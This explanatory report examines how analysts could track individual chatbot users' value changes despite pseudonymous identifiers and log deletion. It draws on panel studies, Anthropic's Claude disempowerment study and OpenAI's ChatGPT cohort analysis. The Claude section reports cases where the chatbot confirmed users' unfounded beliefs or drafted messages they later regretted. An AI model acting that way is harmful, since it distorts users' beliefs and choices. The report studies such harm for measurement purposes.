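# Tracking how individual chatbot users' values change when identities are pseudonymous and logs are deleted

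## What it takes to see one person's values change in chat logs

Chat logs are stored conversations between people and AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. Companies and academics analyse them, mostly with software, to learn what people use chatbots for. Some now also study the values users express, meaning the priorities and moral views their words reveal. Tracking whether one person's values have changed over months or years is harder, because companies commonly store conversations under a pseudonymous identifier (a code, such as an account number, cookie or hashed internet address, that stands in for a name) and much of the text is later deleted.

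In April 2024, an invented user named Teresa asks a chatbot to help her resign from a job abroad because her father is ill. She writes that a daughter does not get to weigh up this sort of thing. In July 2026, she asks for help telling her brother that she will pay towards a carer but will not move home, and that she thinks parents have no right to expect that of their children. Anyone who read the two conversations together would say that her sense of duty to family had weakened.

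To say that Teresa's values changed, an analyst needs evidence that both messages came from her. Establishing that two records belong to the same person is called linkage. The analyst also needs the text from both dates, and the messages must come from comparable situations, or a difference in subject will look like a difference in values. Teresa's messages are hard to compare because one is about a sick father and the other is about a family argument over money.

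### The measurement model

Suppose the analyst gives every conversation a score for how strongly it expresses duty to family. For person *i* at time *t*, counted in years from that person's first conversation, the score is a sum of five parts:

score(*i*, *t*) = *u*(*i*) + *d*(*i*) × *t* + *a*(topic) + *c*(date, model version) + *e*(*i*, *t*)

Here *u* is the person's usual level, and *d* is their drift, or how much that level changes each year. The term *a* is the effect of the topic and situation, *c* is the effect of the calendar date and chatbot version, and *e* is noise, including passing moods, careless phrasing and scoring mistakes. A value trajectory is the sequence of values a person expresses over time, and drift is its slope. The aim is to measure drift because it is the only term that is both specific to the person and builds up over time. The usual level is fixed, the topic effect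 varies by conversation, and a new season or model affects many users at once.

Subtracting the first score from the second cancels the person's usual level, leaving drift plus any differences due to topic, date and noise. This works only if both scores come from the same person. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, fitted a model of this kind, with a starting level and a yearly slope for each person, to 1,599 Dutch adults who answered the same questions about values seven times between 2008 and 2020. The value on their list closest to family duty is conformity, which they measured by how much people prized being polite and obedient. The standard deviation of starting levels was about 0.53, after allowing for age, generation, gender and education. The standard deviation of yearly slopes was about 0.022, so over two years,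 the change in a person whose slope is one standard deviation from the average differs from the average change by about 0.045. If the analyst wrongly links Teresa's first message to another woman's second, the result includes the gap between the two women's usual levels. The standard deviation of that gap is about 0.75, some seventeen times the two-year figure for drift.

Noise is also large. Across the nine values that Leijen and colleagues tracked, the correlation between people's rankings in 2008 and 2009 averaged 0.53, and between 2008 and 2020 it was still 0.44. Most of the drop from a perfect correlation appeared within one year, which is too soon for slow drift to explain it. Two conversations are therefore weak evidence of whether Teresa's values changed, and the analyst would want many from each period to average out the noise. Some values also fluctuate more than others. Lake, Bardi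 and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, compared the values of 2,875 Australian adults two years apart and found that values people rated as more important tended to be more stable.

Values do change over time, mostly among young people. In the Dutch panel, values changed most among people born between 1980 and 1992. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which also fits a separate slope to each person, reports that people who joined a panel before age fifty moved towards more socially focused values over 11 years.

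The topic term covers who the user is with as well as what they are writing about. In *Binding moral values gain importance in the presence of close others*, Yudkin, Gantman and colleagues (2021) used a phone app to ask 1,166 people at irregular times whom they were with and how much various moral behaviours mattered to them. The closer people were to their companions, the higher they rated loyalty, authority and purity, and these ratings rose more steeply than those for fairness and care. The effect was small, but online experiments in which people only imagined a close or distant companion showed an effect in the same direction. So Teresa may write differently about duty when her father is in the next room.

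Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller (2026), in *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, pooled 31,981 American questionnaires from 2007 to 2020 into one composite year and found that the importance of conformity rose and fell twice. The pattern resembled an earlier finding for loyalty, authority and purity, which Americans endorsed most in spring and autumn and least in midsummer and midwinter. Teresa wrote her April message near a peak and her July message near a trough. But different people answered each week, so the cycle describes the group average and may not hold for her.

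In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Users settled into habitual wording within a handful of sessions, then began to vary it again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The study examined how people phrase requests, not their values, but a scorer has to infer values from phrasing.

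An analyst with many users can estimate the effect of a season or a model release, because it reaches everyone on known dates. But if all users share a steady trend, such as becoming slightly less dutiful each year, the analyst can't distinguish average drift from an effect of the calendar. Without a further assumption, the analyst can use the logs to estimate only how far Teresa moved relative to other users over the same dates.

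### Change within people and differences between them

Within-person change is the difference between a person's later and earlier values. In pooled data, it is easy to confuse with differences between people. *Justification trajectories for pension inequality in Chile (2016–2023)* separates the two in a standard way. It uses each person's average over all dates to measure differences between people, and each reading's deviation from that average to measure change within a person. Someone who scores 3, 4 and 5 has an average of 4 and deviations of −1, 0 and +1, while someone who scores 1 every time has an average of 1 and deviations of zero.

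The average across all users can change even when individual users barely do. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) traced about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individual users' messages became only 6 to 10 percent more complex. The population's shift towards longer sentences and more demanding tasks was about three times as large, because people who joined later wrote differently from their first day. That shift could be mistaken for people learning. The study measured habits of use, but an analyst who charted all users' average "family duty" score by month could similarly mistake the arrival of new users for a change in existing users' values.

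Hicke and Tomlinson caution that users may each have moved in different directions, which their averages would not show.

### Net and gross change

Suppose that half of 1,000 users think grown children owe their parents care, and the other half think they don't. Two years later, 150 users from each half have switched to the opposite view.

| | A at second date | B at second date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
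| **A at first date** | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| **B at first date** | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The shares are 50 percent on both dates, so net change, the shift in the group's average, is zero. Gross change, the number of people who moved in either direction, is 300, or 30 percent. Two separate polls would give only the totals in the table's margins, which are consistent with anywhere from none to all 1,000 people having moved. To fill in the inner cells, the analyst has to recognise the same people on both dates.

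Group totals can stay fairly stable while individuals change their opinions. The encyclopedia article *Panel Studies* describes 760 residents of Elmira, New York, who told interviewers in August and again in October 1948 how they meant to vote. No group, including the undecided, grew or shrank by more than about 6 percentage points, but 18 percent of the residents had changed position.

Scoring errors inflate gross change but leave net change largely unaffected in this example. If nobody changes their mind but a classifier mislabels one user in ten, independently at each date, the shares still come out at about 50 percent, while about 180 of the 1,000 users appear to have switched sides. Scoring quality therefore matters more for counting movers than for charting an average.

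### Expressed values and held values

A conversation shows the values a person expresses, which may differ from the values she holds and that guide her choices. Teresa, for example, could be writing on her brother's behalf, or could just be angry that afternoon.

Who a person is writing to also matters. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) examined 79 chat logs that 18 people supplied from their conversations with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. A language model rated each conversation for the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. From those ratings alone, a simple classifier matched an unseen conversation to the right contact or group 36.8 percent of the time, against 23.0 percent by chance. Before seeing any output, the participants described how their relationships differed, and their answers, excluding neutral ones, agreed with the system on the direction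 of the difference in 71.2 percent of cases. That figure somewhat overstates the system's accuracy, because the questions covered the largest differences it had found. Still, people seem to voice different priorities to different listeners during the same period of their lives. A user who treats a chatbot as a search box in 2024 and as a confidant in 2026 has in effect changed listeners, and may voice different priorities for that reason.

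*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) reports a study in which chatbot users judged how well a language model had inferred their values from their conversations. The study used a set of interview tools called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). Twenty participants, all in their twenties, texted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4, and averaged 159 messages each. Day had instructions to behave like a curious friend, but none to ask about values. Participants also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire, with three items for each of 19 values in a later version of Schwartz's list, rated on a six-point scale. A language model then mapped the topics of each person's chats, answered moral and personal questions in that person's voice, and completed the questionnaire as it predicted the person would. Participants judged the results in a two-hour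 interview, partly without knowing the source of each version.

The twenty participants rated their agreement that the topic map reflected their values at 3.95 out of 5 on average. On personal questions, they rated answers that drew on their chats 4.83 out of 6 for likeness, compared with 2.27 for answers written to be their opposite. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values.

On the questionnaire, a harder test, the model's answer matched the participant's exactly on 30.1 percent of items and came within one point on 63.6 percent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people answering at random would come within one point of each other 44 percent of the time. When participants were asked which chart described their values better, without being told how each was made, three quarters chose the one based on their own answers.

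People often objected to the degree of a score or to the flimsy evidence behind it. One man found that the model had marked him down on wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. Another had rated a secure and stable country at 5, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up, treating silence as indifference. He half agreed after reading the explanation, which is a reason to be wary of using people's approval as proof that a score is right.

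The model's errors are discouraging for Teresa's case. It tended to overstate independence and understate tradition, which is close to duty to parents. On tradition, it matched participants exactly on only 19 percent of items. A constant bias would cancel when the analyst subtracts one date's score from another's, provided that the same software produced both. A newer model will have different biases, so the analyst will have to rescore everything with it, which is a reason to keep the old text and not just the old scores. Subtraction does not remove the error of treating silence as indifference. If Teresa talks about her parents in 2024 and mostly about spreadsheets in 2026, a model that makes this error will show a false decline. Koo and colleagues guard against this with a separate "no data" code; when they left it out in pilot tests, models gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed.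 Yun and colleagues scored each person only once, so their figures describe the error in a single score, and the error in a measured change remains unknown.

### Four obstacles in the records

All of this assumes that the analyst has both of Teresa's messages and knows they are hers. A company that keeps conversations only for a fixed period may have erased the 2024 message before she writes the 2026 one. Teresa may also delete messages herself, and she is more likely to delete an outburst about her family than a recipe. If she uses the chatbot while logged out, her conversations aren't attached to an account, so the analyst may have the full text without knowing it is hers. If she gets a new phone, clears her cookies or opens a second account, her identifier can change, and her record then looks like several people with short histories.

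## Claude: a study limited to single conversations and short retention

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has come close to asking whether conversations like Teresa's change people's values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025 for signs that Claude might displace a user's own beliefs, values or choices. The researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. To study trends, they had to use conversations that people had chosen to rate, because Anthropic does not keep other conversations long enough.

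### Three kinds of distortion

The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what someone's own values were, so they mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm. Reality distortion potential is high when Claude confirms an unfounded belief, for example by assuring Teresa that her brother is plotting to get the family home. Value judgment distortion potential is high when a user hands moral questions to Claude, for example if Teresa asked whether she was a bad daughter and adopted the answer. Action distortion potential is high when a user leaves value-laden decisions to Claude, for example by letting it write every message in a family quarrel.

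Anthropic estimated the rate of severe reality distortion potential at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe value judgment distortion potential at 1 in 2,100 and severe action distortion potential at 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

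Despite its name, value judgment distortion potential measures how far a user delegates moral judgment, not how the user's values change. Teresa could ask in both 2024 and 2026 whether she was failing her father and get the same rating each time, even though her sense of duty had weakened in between. A series of these ratings would track her reliance on Claude's verdicts, while her values might follow a quite different course.

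The researchers coded how the potential for distortion changed over the course of each conversation. Reality distortion potential usually escalated, as users built on beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Value judgment distortion potential mostly stayed level, as users asked for one verdict after another about the same situation. Change within a single conversation is the only change in a person that the design could detect.

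### How the software reads conversations

The study relied on Clio, a system that uses Claude to read conversations in place of Anthropic's staff. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version. A model first extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Clio then turns one of these facets into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and groups the embeddings into clusters with the k-means algorithm. A model reads a sample from each cluster, writes a title and summary, and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter public account of the system, analysts see only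 the clusters.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the categories with 94 percent accuracy. An audit based on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

Sharma and colleagues added ratings to this process, which then ran in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Of 1,499,397 conversations, 110,233 remained.
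2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of distortion potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Where distortion potential was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred, which the researchers call actualised distortion.
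3. The same model wrote short descriptions of what Claude and the user had done.
4. Clio grouped these descriptions and summarised each group.

The researchers compared the ratings with those of a person who labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 matched the human rating exactly in 74 percent of cases and came within one level in 96 percent. On a four-level scale, two random ratings would fall within one level of each other 62.5 percent of the time, so the exact matches are more informative. In a separate test, the screening step threw out about 12 percent of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe.

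Errors of this size are tolerable when roughly estimating how common a pattern is, but less so when comparing one person at two dates. If a quarter of the ratings were wrong, independently at each date, about 45 percent of the pairs would contain at least one wrong rating.

### One transcript at a time

Sharma and colleagues write that "privacy restrictions limit us to analyzing single chat transcripts". They count this among the study's main limitations, because whether a user acted on Claude's advice often becomes clear only in a later conversation.

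Anthropic has the identifiers it would technically need to link a user's conversations, at least until those conversations are deleted, but it reserves linkage for enforcing its rules. Clio needs some record of the account behind each conversation to apply its minimum number of accounts per cluster. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops that minimum and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In its summary of the disempowerment study, Anthropic says that research "at the user level" could help it build safeguards that respond to sustained patterns. Sharma and colleagues likewise recommend analysing several sessions from the same user, along with interviews and randomised trials.

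The limits of working with single transcripts are clearest in the results on actualised distortion. The software found signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations, where users had adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it. It found actualised action distortion in 0.018 percent, typically where people had sent messages Claude drafted and later regretted it. It found no actualised value judgment distortion.

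With no cases in 1.5 million conversations, a common rule of thumb gives an upper limit of about 1 in 500,000. But this limit covers only cases the software could detect, and it could detect a case only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret. A user who regrets adopting Claude's view may never come back to say so. Users also won't express regret about a shift in their values that they haven't noticed, which Sharma and colleagues compare to people losing themselves in a relationship and realising it years later. A single conversation also lacks a baseline. On its own, Teresa's 2026 message would read as the settled opinion of a woman who had never felt bound to care for her parents.

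Another reason to discount the zero is that the researchers could not confirm that their detector would recognise actualised value judgment distortion. They tuned the detectors for the other two kinds of actualised distortion on a handful of real examples, but could not find one for value judgments. The paper does report a below-average approval rate for actualised value judgment distortion among user-rated conversations, which implies that the detector flagged some there. Without a confirmed example, it is hard to tell whether those flags were right.

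### A year of rated conversations

For the historical analysis, Sharma and colleagues classified 563,612 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They sampled about 42,857 a month from October 2024 to October 2025 and a smaller number from November 2025.

The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. The share of users who seemed vulnerable rose more steeply than the shares for the other three conditions. Signs of actualised distortion also became more common in the summer, then somewhat less common.

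One possible explanation for the increase was that people had started rating more conversations about personal matters. The six subject areas with the highest rates of distortion potential, which included mental health and personal relationships, each made up a growing share of rated conversations. But the rates also rose within these areas, so a change in subject cannot account for the whole increase.

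That check does not rule out several explanations. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or the people who give feedback may have become a more vulnerable group. The researchers think it unlikely that people's lives were getting steadily harder. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. The new models may also have attracted different users or changed what existing users asked for.

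Improvements in Claude could have raised the rate without an increase in troubling conversations. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 400 are complaints about failed tasks and 50 show distortion potential. If a better model halves the complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the same 50 make up 6.25 percent of the total instead of 5 percent. The comparison within subject areas reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because users can also give a conversation about a relationship a thumbs-down for an ordinary mistake.

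The sample seems to have been changing, since the proportion of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later. Rated conversations also seem to differ greatly from ordinary ones. Actualised reality distortion reached about 1 percent of rated conversations in August 2025, about twenty times the rate in the ordinary conversations from December. The months differ, and the researchers advise against comparing the two sets of absolute rates, but the gap is large enough to be a reason not to treat rated conversations as representative of everyday use.

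The historical analysis is a repeated cross-section, which draws a fresh sample at each date. It can show net change in the conversations that people rate, but not whether any individual came to rely more on Claude, because newcomers can shift the average, as they did at Bing Copilot.

Linking each user's rated conversations would have solved much of this, but Anthropic removes the information needed to link them. According to its help article *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole of a rated conversation for up to five years, but detaches it from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. If Teresa had clicked thumbs-up in both April 2024 and July 2026, both conversations could still exist, but an analyst would have no record that the same woman wrote them.

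### What the companies keep

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives different retention periods for consumers' chats depending on whether the user has deleted them, rated them, or allowed Anthropic to train models on them, and whether automated systems have flagged them as breaking the rules. The table compares these periods with those in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

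| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini (signed in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Saved chat the user leaves alone** | As long as "reasonably necessary"; no number of days | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| **Chat the user deletes** | Deleted from Anthropic's systems within 30 days | Deleted from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless already detached from the account or needed for security or legal reasons | Leaves the user's activity, but copies that human reviewers have seen remain for up to 3 years |
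| **Temporary or incognito chat** | Not used for training | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
| **Other copies** | Training: up to 5 years, de-identified. Rated: 5 years. Flagged: up to 2 years, with safety scores for up to 7 | De-identified copies can outlast deletion; no period given | Reviewed chats and feedback: up to 3 years, detached from the account |

Legal duties can override these retention periods. In 2025, for example, OpenAI had to temporarily suspend its usual deletions under a court order in a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*.

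If Teresa had used Gemini with today's default setting, her April 2024 message would have disappeared in October 2025, nine months before she wrote the second. In ChatGPT, both messages would still be in her history unless she had deleted one.

Teresa can read the messages in her chat history, but that does not make them available for research. Claude's users also control their chat histories, yet Sharma and colleagues could not draw on a year of ordinary conversations. OpenAI names four purposes for which authorised people may read what users write: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving its models, which users can refuse. Reading Teresa's two messages side by side to study her values is not one of these purposes. The list covers only reading by people and does not settle what software may do with the chats.

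The copies that companies set aside for their own use, such as Anthropic's training data and Google's reviewed chats, can survive for years, but they lack the link to an account that an analyst would need to follow one person over time. A company could in principle keep both the text and the link for a long period, but an analyst cannot assume that it does.

Flagged chats on Claude are unusual because Anthropic can keep their scores for up to five years after deleting the text. The scores concern violations of Anthropic's rules, so they would provide little information about values such as family duty. But a company can evidently keep a score after deleting the text, although nobody could then rescore the conversation with a newer model.

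### What a short window costs

How much does it matter if the retention window, the period for which an analyst can use the conversations, is a month instead of two years? Suppose that the analyst can link all of Teresa's conversations within the window and scores each one for family duty. Her drift is the slope of a straight line through the scores. If the errors in the scores are independent and have variance *s*², the standard formula for the uncertainty of that slope is:

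variance of slope = *s*² / sum of (time of each score − average time)²

The denominator is large when scores lie far from the middle of the window. For scores spread evenly over a window of *W* years, the average squared distance from the middle is about *W*²/12. With *n* scores, the sum is about *n* × *W*²/12, which gives:

variance of slope ≈ 12 × *s*² / (*n* × *W*²)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the estimated slope. Ten conversations a month would give Teresa 10 scores in 30 days and 240 in 720 days. The table shows the standard error for both cases, and for two others that separate the effect of more scores from the effect of more time. The unit is the standard deviation of the noise in a single score.

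| | 30-day window | 720-day window |
|---|---|---|
| **10 scores** | 13 per year | 0.56 per year |
| **240 scores** | 2.7 per year | 0.11 per year |

Collecting 24 times as many scores in the same month cuts the error by a factor of about five, while spreading the original ten scores over 24 months cuts it by a factor of 24. A company would therefore learn more about drift by keeping a few conversations a year from each user than by keeping every conversation for a month.

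With ten scores in 30 days, Teresa's values would have to move by more than two standard deviations of noise within the month before the slope could be distinguished from chance. A sudden conversion might move them that far, but slow drift would not, and even two years may be too short to detect it. In the Dutch panel described earlier, people's yearly slopes varied only about 4 percent as much as their usual levels. If the noise in one conversation were as large as the differences between people's usual levels, a typical drift would be about 0.04 units a year. After 720 days of data, the error in the estimated slope would still be nearly three times as large. At ten scores a month, the error would take about four years to fall to 0.04.

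These figures are optimistic because they depend on errors being independent. A bad week or a long family dispute would push several scores in the same direction, so ten conversations from one month may contain much less information than ten unrelated ones.

### What pooling can recover

A company with many users can partly make up for a short window by averaging. If it estimates a slope for each of a million users from 30 days of scores, each estimate has a standard error of about 13. Independent errors tend to cancel, so the standard error of the average is 13 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.013, which is small enough to detect an average drift of 0.04 a year. The company could erase each month's text, start again with the next month's, and add up the average changes. Because each slope compares a user's scores only with that same user's other scores, the arrival of new users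 would not by itself be mistaken for drift. The company would need identifiers that last a month, which is more linkage than Sharma and colleagues had but far less than a permanent record.

Averaging over more people does not make the individual estimates more precise, so Teresa's slope still has an error of 13. It also does not reveal gross change, because upward and downward drifts cancel.

In theory, an analyst could estimate how much drift varies across users without measuring any one person well, because true differences in drift make the estimated slopes vary slightly more than noise alone would. This would take more than 20 billion users, even if the analyst knew the noise variance exactly, because the variance due to noise is nearly 180 (about 13 squared), while the variance due to drift is less than 0.002 (about 0.04 squared).

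The average can also be wrong, because some disturbances affect all users at once. Suppose a new model leads people to write more freely, raising everyone's score by a tenth of a standard deviation halfway through the month. A line fitted to a step in the middle of a window has a slope of about 1.5 times the size of the step divided by the length of the window. Over 30 days, this would look like a drift of 1.8 standard deviations a year, more than 40 times the typical drift assumed above. Adding users would narrow the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting it. Over 720 days, the same step would produce a false drift of about 0.08 standard deviations a year, still about twice the typical drift. Seasonal changes cause similar errors, because a 30-day window may catch only the rising or falling part of a cycle.

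An analyst can remove a shared step if some users receive the new model later than others, since the late group shows what would have happened without the new model. The comparison is cleanest when the company assigns the dates at random. Claude.ai ran several models at once in December 2025: Sonnet 4.5 handled 62 percent of conversations, Haiku 4.5 22 percent and Opus 4.5 13 percent. But if people used different models because of their tasks or subscriptions, a difference in their scores could come from differences between the users as much as from the models.

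## ChatGPT: following sign-up cohorts instead of people

OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT*, used the date each account first appeared, which the Claude study did not use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) grouped users by the quarter in which they started and compared the groups over time. This is a cohort design, in which a fixed trait, here the sign-up date, determines each group's members. They found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent of the total in June 2024 to 73 percent in June 2025, mostly because existing users changed what they used ChatGPT for. The study did not measure values, but a similar comparison could show whether groups of users were becoming less attached to family duty.

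### The datasets

The longest-running dataset covers every account on a consumer plan but contains no message text. It gives the number of messages each account sent on each day since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, along with the date of first use, country, subscription plan and, where the user gave an age, a broad age band.

To study message content, the researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. They also drew two samples from a subset of about 130,000 users. One contained 1.58 million messages, in proportion to how much each user wrote. The other was smaller and included at most six messages per user, so that heavy users could not dominate it.

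An outside vendor gathered public information about the jobs and education of the same 130,000 people. The researchers could analyse it only in a "data clean room", a sealed computing environment that runs calculations on two parties' records without letting either see the other's. Each calculation needed approval from a committee of six co-authors and from the data partner, and its results could cover only groups of at least 100 users. If the data included 99 anaesthesiologists, for example, the researchers would have to put them in a broader group such as medical professionals. The vendor deleted the employment data when the study ended, so nobody can use it for a second measurement.

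### How software labelled the messages

OpenAI's software first stripped personal details from each message, and no researcher read any of the text. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then classified the message using a fixed list of labels. It was also given up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear on its own.

The researchers tested the labels on 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, which human annotators also labelled. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The model's kappa with the most common human answer was 0.83 on whether a message was related to work, compared with an average of 0.66 between pairs of humans. It was 0.56 on topics and only 0.14 on whether the user seemed satisfied with the chatbot's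 answer, where agreement between humans was also low, at 0.20. Inferring someone's values is probably more like judging their satisfaction than like judging whether a message is about work, because values and satisfaction are both states of mind that the rater has to guess from a few lines of text.

None of the labels concerned values. The model would probably label both of Teresa's requests as personal writing rather than "relationships and personal reflection", a category that made up just 1.9 percent of messages. It might also label the resignation as work and the message to her brother as non-work. Her requests would then add to the shift away from work, but the labels wouldn't record her weaker sense of duty.

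### What OpenAI could have linked

OpenAI could have compared many users' earlier and later messages, because its software had to identify which messages came from the same account to take up to six from each user. The researchers used this link to calculate how each person divided their use over the whole period, but did not report how that division changed. OpenAI had also linked messages this way before. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) tied conversations to internal user identifiers and followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months.

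An analyst could learn little about any one person from six messages. With the messages spread over the sample's 14 and a half months, the estimate of that person's yearly drift would have an error of about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise in one score. The typical drift assumed for Claude's users was 0.04 on the same scale. Averaging over 130,000 users would reduce the error to about 0.003, provided that the errors were independent and every message contained some evidence about the value being tracked.

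OpenAI can't compare a conversation with one it has already erased, and it can't be sure that two email addresses belong to the same person. If Teresa, who signed up in 2024, abandoned her account and opened another in 2026, she would appear to have left the 2024 cohort, and her new account would count as a new user.

OpenAI has since moved further away from tracking individual users. OpenAI (2026) says the goal of Signals, its regular release of usage statistics, is "not to track individual usage". According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the software now detaches each message from its account before classifying it. The first release, based on 100,000 messages a month, gave monthly shares by topic, age group and subscription plan, with noise added to protect individual messages. It had no column for account or sign-up date, so outsiders could not use it to repeat the cohort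 comparison. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026.

### Who was missing from the sample

Chatterji and colleagues left out five kinds of material when they sampled messages:

- messages from people who were not logged in;
- conversations that users had deleted;
- accounts that had closed or that OpenAI had banned;
- users who had refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages;
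- users who gave their age as under 18.

The researchers excluded all logged-out messages because they had them only from March 2025, although people have been able to use ChatGPT without logging in since April 2024. Adding them partway through would have caused a sudden shift in the data. Suppose that 70 percent of logged-in users' messages are non-work, and that logged-out users send 15 percent of all messages, of which 85 percent are non-work. Including the logged-out messages would raise the overall non-work share from 70 to about 72 percent, even if no user's behavior had changed.

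OpenAI included logged-out users in its count of 700 million weekly ChatGPT users by July 2025. It counted logged-in users by email address and logged-out users by browser cookie, a file that a website stores in the browser. A logged-out user who uses two devices, or clears their cookies and returns, in the same week counts twice. According to OpenAI's *Privacy policy*, cookies help preserve logged-out visitors' preferences between sessions, so a cookie could in principle connect some of a person's visits. It would not connect those visits to the person's account or to visits from another browser.

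A person can also keep some conversations out of the record. OpenAI explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that Temporary Chats do not appear in a user's history and that it does not train models on them. If Teresa discusses family matters only in Temporary Chats, her ordinary history may contain little except recipes and spreadsheets.

### From 53 to 73 percent

In June 2024, people on consumer plans sent about 451 million messages a day, of which an estimated 238 million were unrelated to work. A year later, the daily total was 2,627 million, of which an estimated 1,911 million were unrelated to work. The totals are exact, but the split is estimated from the restricted sample, on the assumption that the missing messages resembled the rest.

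The non-work share could have grown by 20 percentage points because earlier users changed or because new users arrived with different habits. The table gives an invented example of each. In both, people who joined during the year send 60 percent of messages at the end of the year.

| Non-work share of messages | Existing users change | Newcomers differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier users, June 2024** | 53% | 53% |
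| **Earlier users, June 2025** | 72% | 53% |
| **New users, June 2025** | 74% | 86% |
| **All users, June 2025** | 73% | 73% |

The two columns have the same overall figures and differ only in the cohort rows. Chatterji and colleagues found a pattern like the one in the left column. Later cohorts used ChatGPT somewhat more for non-work purposes, but the non-work share also rose within each cohort, and the line for people who had joined by June 2024 closely tracked the line for everyone.

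On Reddit, newcomers had the opposite effect. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) found that the average comment became about 15 percent shorter between 2009 and 2014. Yet comments by people who had joined in 2009 became about 8 percent longer, and every other yearly cohort with more than one year of data also wrote longer comments at the end than at the start. The overall average fell because each new cohort wrote shorter comments and the later cohorts were much larger. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data.

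The mix of people using ChatGPT is still changing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 are sending a growing share of messages in nearly every country, with increases of more than 10 percentage points over a year in France and Czechia. If older people express a stronger sense of family duty, the average across messages could rise without anyone becoming more dutiful.

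A cohort's mix of messages can change even if none of its members change their own mix. Suppose a cohort consists of an office worker, who sends five work messages a day in both years, and a student, who sends five non-work messages a day in the first year and fifteen in the second. The cohort's non-work share rises from 50 to 75 percent, although the office worker still sends only work messages and the student only non-work messages. Something similar may have happened at ChatGPT, where daily work messages more than tripled over the year while non-work messages grew eightfold. The cohort result shows that new users were not the main cause of the shift, but it doesn't show how many people changed the balance of their own use.

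### Applying the comparison to values

An analyst using this method to study family duty would have to count each person equally. Otherwise, a few people who began writing daily about their parents could shift the cohort's average. The analyst would also need to use the same scoring model and a comparable mix of topics at every date. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing tasks fell from 36 to 24 percent of messages, while requests for information rose from 14 to 24 percent. To keep such shifts from looking like changes in values, the analyst could average the scores within each topic and then combine the topics in the same proportions at every date.

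The sample would have to be larger than OpenAI's, though not impossibly large. Suppose again that the noise in one score is as large as the differences between people's usual levels, and that a cohort's average drifts by 0.04 a year. If the analyst draws *n* different people at each of two dates, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 2/√*n*. Reducing it to 0.02, half a year's drift, requires 10,000 people at each date. If only 1.9 percent of messages are personal enough to score, the analyst must sample about 530,000 messages per cohort per date. That is nearly half of OpenAI's main sample, but a tiny fraction of the 2.6 billion messages people were sending each day by June 2025.

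### People who quit

A cohort's average can change because some members leave. Suppose 1,000 people join in the same quarter and half of them express a strong sense of family duty. If 200 of that half stop using ChatGPT, the share who express it among the remaining users falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

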